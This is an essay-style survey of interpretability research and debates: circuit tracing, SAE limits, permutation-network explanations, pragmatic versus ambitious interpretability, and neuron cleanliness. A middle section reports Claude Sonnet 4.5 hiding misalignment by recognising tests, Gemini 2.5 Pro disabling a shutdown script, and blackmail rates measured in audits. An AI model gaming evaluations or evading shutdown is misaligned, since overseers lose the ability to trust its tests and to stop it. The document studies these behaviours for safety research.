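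Prediction matters because a researcher can tell a plausible story about almost any set of activations after the fact. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes two student projects whose explanations led to correct predictions. In one, Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando were studying hallucinations with sparse autoencoders when they noticed features that seemed to track whether the model could recall any facts about a person or thing in the text. If these features determine whether the model answers a question, changing them should change whether it answers. Steering with the features had that effect, making models give made-up answers where they would have said "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to simple questions.

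In the other project, Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared a model before and after its training in long written reasoning. The two versions mostly predicted the same next tokens, but they differed greatly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the model goes back over its work. Given the text up to "Wait", the older version could continue reasonably well. The students guessed that training had mainly taught the model when to backtrack. To test this, they had the older version write the text and used the newer one only to signal when to backtrack. This hybrid recovered a substantial part of the newer model's performance.

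Understanding a model is different from learning something new from it. Schut and colleagues (2023) looked for unfamiliar chess ideas in AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself. They found directions in its activations that corresponded to strategic concepts and kept the concepts that a second network could learn from examples. Then they showed four grandmasters positions illustrating these concepts, along with AlphaZero's moves. All four became better at solving positions of the same kind, without needing to know how AlphaZero computes a move.

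### Circuit tracing

Anthropic introduced circuit tracing in March 2025 in two papers, *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Circuit tracing is the most prominent attempt to explain how a commercial language model produces a particular answer. The procedure has five steps.

1. **Train a replacement for the feed-forward blocks.** The replacement is a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts a feed-forward block's output from the block's input. In the cross-layer version that Anthropic used, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one.
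2. **Fit the replacement to one prompt.** The analyst runs the original model and records where each attention head attended and how layer normalisation rescaled the activations. She fixes both at those values. She also adds an error term wherever the transcoder's prediction differs from the real output, so that the replacement gives exactly the original answer on this prompt.
3. **Build the attribution graph.** Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likeliest outputs. With attention and normalisation fixed, the path from one feature to the next is linear, so each connection has a simple value:

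   contribution of s to t = (strength of s) × (weight from s to t)

4. **Simplify the graph.** Software removes nodes that barely affect the output, and a person groups features with similar meanings.
5. **Intervene on the original model.** The analyst suppresses or strengthens a group of features and checks whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts. This step is necessary because the graph describes the replacement, which may reach the same answer by a different route.

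The best-known example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, or it could first work out the state and then its capital. The graph contained features for Texas between those for Dallas and those that promote the answer "Austin". The invented figures below show how an analyst would read the connections into a feature for saying "Austin", ignoring a constant term.

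| Source | Strength | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" features | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| "Say a capital" features | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| "Dallas" features, directly | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Error terms | – | – | 0.8 |
| Total | | | 5.0 |

Here the Texas features supply 48% of the input, the shortcut from Dallas supplies 12%, and 16% is unexplained. The real graph also contained both routes. To test the route through Texas, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". A model that relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not have done that.

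Anthropic's researchers reported that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged this themselves, and the cases they published are successes. Their largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model, used without the error terms, predicted the same next token as the original model on about half of a varied set of prompts.

Some of the failures follow from the procedure. Because the analyst holds attention fixed, the graph can't show why a head attended to one token rather than another, which is sometimes what the analyst most needs to know. In the bracket tasks, for example, the model mainly had to find the right earlier token. Error terms can carry much of the influence in a graph, and features that matter because something kept them inactive don't appear. A graph also covers only one prompt, so showing that the model handles all state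 capitals this way would take many more graphs or a different method.

### Three explanations of the same small networks

A network can be hard to explain even when researchers can test it on every possible input. The clearest case is networks trained to combine permutations, which are rearrangements of a set of objects. Five objects have 120 permutations. Each network receives two of them and must name the single permutation that has the same effect as applying both. There are only 14,400 pairs, so researchers can check every answer.

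Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that the networks use representations, a standard tool of algebra. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each permutation, so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the permutations. On this account, the network's score for a candidate answer c is proportional to

trace(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹))

where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If c is the right answer, the three matrices multiply to the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace (4 for a 4 × 4 matrix). The evidence came from the networks' weights and activations and from deleting parts of the computation.

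Stander and colleagues then studied similar networks and described a different algorithm, based on cosets. One coset, for example, consists of the 24 permutations that move the first object to third place. In their account, neurons track which cosets a and b belong to, and the network combines this information across many cosets to identify the answer. They called their account a complete reverse engineering. The two accounts are easy to confuse because coset membership can be expressed using the entries of representation matrices, so finding those entries in the activations doesn't establish that the network multiplies matrices.

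In 2024, Wu, Jaburi, Drori and Gross found structure that neither account had described, and they used a much stricter test. A good enough explanation should let someone prove a network's accuracy using less computation than it takes to check all 14,400 pairs. Their explanation gave a proof that ran about three times faster than that check and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. They could get no meaningful guarantee from the two earlier explanations alone.

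The earlier researchers were careful, but their tests were too weak to distinguish a good partial account from a complete one. Most tests of language models probably have the same weakness. The newest account may not be final either, since it gave no 95% guarantee for more than half of the networks.

### Whether reverse engineering has made enough progress

Even partial accounts take a lot of work, which raises the question of how much effort should go into complete ones. Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to aim at nearly complete reverse engineering and now recommends pragmatic interpretability. In this approach, researchers start from a concrete problem that matters for the safety of future AI, choose a proxy task (a version of the problem they can test today), and then try the simplest methods first.

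The team's first reason is disappointment with sparse autoencoders, which it spent much of 2024 working on. It measured progress mainly by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations for a given number of active features. Better designs lowered the reconstruction error, but the team couldn't work out what a lower error meant or how low it needed to be.

The usual way of reporting that error also made it look smaller than it was. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that replacing one layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction typically made a model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. A reconstruction can "recover" 90% of the loss and still do this much damage, because the last small improvements in prediction take the most computing power to achieve.

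Google DeepMind learned more once it tried SAEs on practical tasks. It had expected classifiers built from a few SAE features to generalize better to unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, but they mostly didn't. SAEs were more useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as the features for familiar names. When researchers already knew what they wanted to study, building a suitable dataset worked better, which is consistent with SAEs' poor scores in AxBench. The team also lists obstacles that better SAEs wouldn't remove, such as self-repair, in which other parts of a model compensate for a disabled component and make it look less important than it is.

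Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, replied a few days later that the ambitious programme was still viable. Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving a personal opinion. Gao's main evidence is a comparison with a well-known circuit from 2022, which explained how a small GPT-2 model works out which of two people in a sentence receives something. That circuit had more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and left out the feed-forward blocks. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons.

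However, Gao and colleagues train new models for this purpose, with very few connections between components. They admit that this makes the comparison harder but expect that the technique can be extended to existing models. So far, the result shows that a transformer can be built to be understandable, but not that the technique can explain the models people use.

Gao also disputes the idea that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can replace activations with values predicted from the written explanations of features and measure how much the model's performance drops. They can also use causal scrubbing, which means replacing everything that should be irrelevant if an explanation is correct and checking whether the model still behaves the same way. On the strongest versions of these tests, every existing technique scores exactly zero. Gao takes this to mean that the field has plenty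 of room to measure progress, but a sceptic could fairly conclude that it has a long way to go.

Both sides want measurements but disagree about what to measure. Google DeepMind thinks even ambitious work should be judged by whether it proves useful on tasks. Gao would accept a more rigorous explanation of a tiny model as progress, because researchers could learn from an understandable copy of GPT-1 how to build an understandable GPT-2.

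### Whether partial understanding is enough

The strongest example for the pragmatic side comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for test awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. Google DeepMind emphasises how little this required, since the best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, SAEs did no better, and the researchers had a very incomplete idea of what was going on inside the model.

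White-box methods are not always necessary. While working through maths problems in a test environment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down, which could look like self-preservation. Its chain of thought suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When the prompt stated that shutdown came first, the model always complied. Because changing the prompt was an intervention, this result is better evidence of confusion than the written reasoning alone.

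Gao objects that a fix nobody understands may stop working without warning. A programmer who repairs software by switching settings at random until the error disappears can't tell which later change will bring it back. Future models will probably be very different from current ones, and a person who knows why a safety method works is more likely to see that it is about to fail. For example, the Sonnet 4.5 vector worked, but that gives little indication of whether the same method will work on a model that represents tests differently.

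A commenter on Gao's essay adds that pragmatic methods often find a warning signal and then optimise against it, which rewards the model for hiding the signal. A deeper understanding of the model might help developers fix the underlying problem without optimising against the signal. This is plausible, though nobody has yet shown it on a leading model.

Another commenter doubts that "full understanding" makes sense as a goal. If it means that a person can answer any question about a model, no one can hold that much detail. Unlimited time for each question doesn't help, because being certain of one answer still requires ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. The goal could instead be explanations that are much more reliable than the alternatives, but then it is unclear how ambitious interpretability differs from pragmatic interpretability.

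That objection counts against the goal of complete understanding but not against most of Gao's argument. A developer doesn't need to know everything about a model to benefit from knowing why a particular fix works. Gao also concedes that full understanding may be impossible, but argues that it is worth attempting because the benefits could be unusually large. Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, thinks success is less likely. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in 2025, summarized him as believing that the most ambitious version of the field "is probably dead".

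The permutation networks provide evidence for both sides. It took three teams to explain a network with one hidden layer, which is a discouraging sign for explaining a model with hundreds of billions of weights. But the third explanation yielded a guarantee about every input, which testing on a sample of questions cannot provide.

### How proxy tasks can mislead

A proxy task is useful only if doing well on it is a sign of progress on the real problem. Google DeepMind itself warns that this link can fail, citing Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less informative once people optimise for it. Its example is a lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". The detector could get a perfect score on a benchmark full of such admissions and still miss every lie that the model plans without writing it down.

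*Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports the shift toward practical goals but describes this as the risk present throughout. Barez and colleagues list "the proxy fidelity problem" among the field's open problems.

The Sonnet 4.5 audit came close to such a mistake. Several steering vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested, but did not make it blackmail more often. If the team had counted mentions of tests and stopped when the count reached zero, it would have chosen one of those vectors and concluded that the model behaved well. Optimising for more blackmail would have been no better, because the team was trying to find out how often the model would blackmail. Lindsey, whose team did the work, finds objective tasks helpful as a final check but not particularly helpful during the research. The project began when somebody wondered what would happen if they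 steered the model towards thinking it was in ordinary use.

Google DeepMind allows that kind of curiosity within limits. It suggests exploring for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a task on which the discovery makes a difference. The test should also use a measure that is meaningful outside interpretability. For example, showing that a vector made from test-related prompts changes how often the model blackmails someone is stronger evidence than showing that an SAE feature has a "causally meaningful" effect and a label about testing.

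*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that this compromise is unstable, because researchers who pursue both understanding and a score end up pursuing only the score. Its example is natural language autoencoders, which it considers a failure by both standards because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given description, and the description may be invented. Both complaints are accurate, but the root cause in the reward-model audit was found with the same tool, so calling it a practical failure goes too far.

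Ambitious researchers can make the same mistake. The Google DeepMind team spent a year lowering reconstruction error, a proxy for understanding, and learned less than it had hoped.

### How soon the work should pay off

Google DeepMind wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and especially values results in the next two to five, in case very capable AI arrives soon. It adds that short feedback loops would be worthwhile even if such AI were 20 years away, because long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps.

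In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic argues that this way of choosing projects discourages important science. The critic says Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used, especially if they had considered only plans that would work within a decade. This comparison is selective because it leaves out the people who followed their curiosity and found nothing. A second commenter answers that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. Another points out that curiosity also produced powerful AI, so it is not automatically good for safety.

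Whether practical goals should come first depends heavily on how much time is left and how much of the work AI can do. One defender of ambitious research suggests judging a programme by where it might lead after ten years of effort plus a large amount of AI labour. By that standard, an approach that currently explains only toy models could still be worth pursuing. AI agents would also speed up pragmatic research, so their labour doesn't by itself favour either side, but it does weaken the argument that reverse engineering needs more human hours than anyone will ever spend on it.

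In practice the two camps recommend fairly similar things. Google DeepMind says that ambitious work is one bet among several and should continue, but that an additional researcher is likely to do more good elsewhere. Gao's critic, who thinks full understanding is unattainable, also wants most of the ambitious programmes to continue. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, has made mechanistic explanations of neural networks its central project, which *Returning to ARC* describes as "an ambitious bet". A field with several hundred researchers can pursue both approaches. The pragmatic case is much more convincing as advice to a researcher choosing her next project than as a forecast of what reverse engineering can achieve.

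### Cammarata's claim that networks are "already clean"

Nick Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that models are much easier to read than people had assumed, which would make reverse engineering more promising. Cammarata helped develop the study of individual neurons at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup.

The essay challenges the belief that single neurons mix unrelated concepts too thoroughly to be interpreted. The standard example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers took it as a sign of superposition, the packing of unrelated concepts into shared neurons. If they were right, nobody can read a network directly, and an SAE or something similar has to separate the concepts first. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article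 in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks the neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share.

The broader explanation, which Cammarata calls recursive generalisation, is that neurons extend during training to things related to what they already detect. One neuron started out detecting the letters "iy", then extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Viewed on its own, the finished neuron seems to detect two unrelated things, but its training history connects them.

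Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later design improvements, keeping the size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the new version. Smaller versions used broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than packing unrelated things together as superposition would predict.

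For language models, the evidence is more preliminary. In the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that can be positive or negative has two. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the models, tools and criteria all changed. Cammarata acknowledges that the new percentages also depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what one treats as a single job.

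Online readers responded enthusiastically to the essay, and commercial interest followed. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

Other researchers were less impressed. According to *Media Monitor*'s summary, Christopher Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch and thinks it makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and thinks the essay will give the public unrealistic ideas about the field. The center's own programme is ambitious, so his criticism can't be explained by a preference for quick results. Nanda found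 the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because identifying what a neuron does is only a small part of explaining a computation. An analyst with a correct label for every neuron in a model that answers "Austin" would still have to find out which active neurons mattered for the answer, how they affected one another, and what attention contributed. Researchers studying the permutation networks could likewise describe what the neurons responded to and still disagree about the algorithm. Cammarata accepts that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

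The number of neurons involved is also a problem. In a companion paper, Curt Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire kept only the most active neurons on each token and set the rest to zero. One Qwen model uses only some parts of each layer for a given token, and those parts contain 4,096 neurons per layer. Keeping 320 of them in each layer raised the prediction error by just 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about 20 times as many per token. Explanations may therefore get longer as models grow, even if every neuron in them is understandable.

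Part of Cammarata's argument has some independent support. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that superposition in the feed-forward neurons would create too much interference between features. She does expect something like superposition in the residual stream, because compression is more necessary there. If she is right, an analyst could read the feed-forward neurons directly but would still need another method for the activations that pass between blocks, which most probes and steering vectors use.
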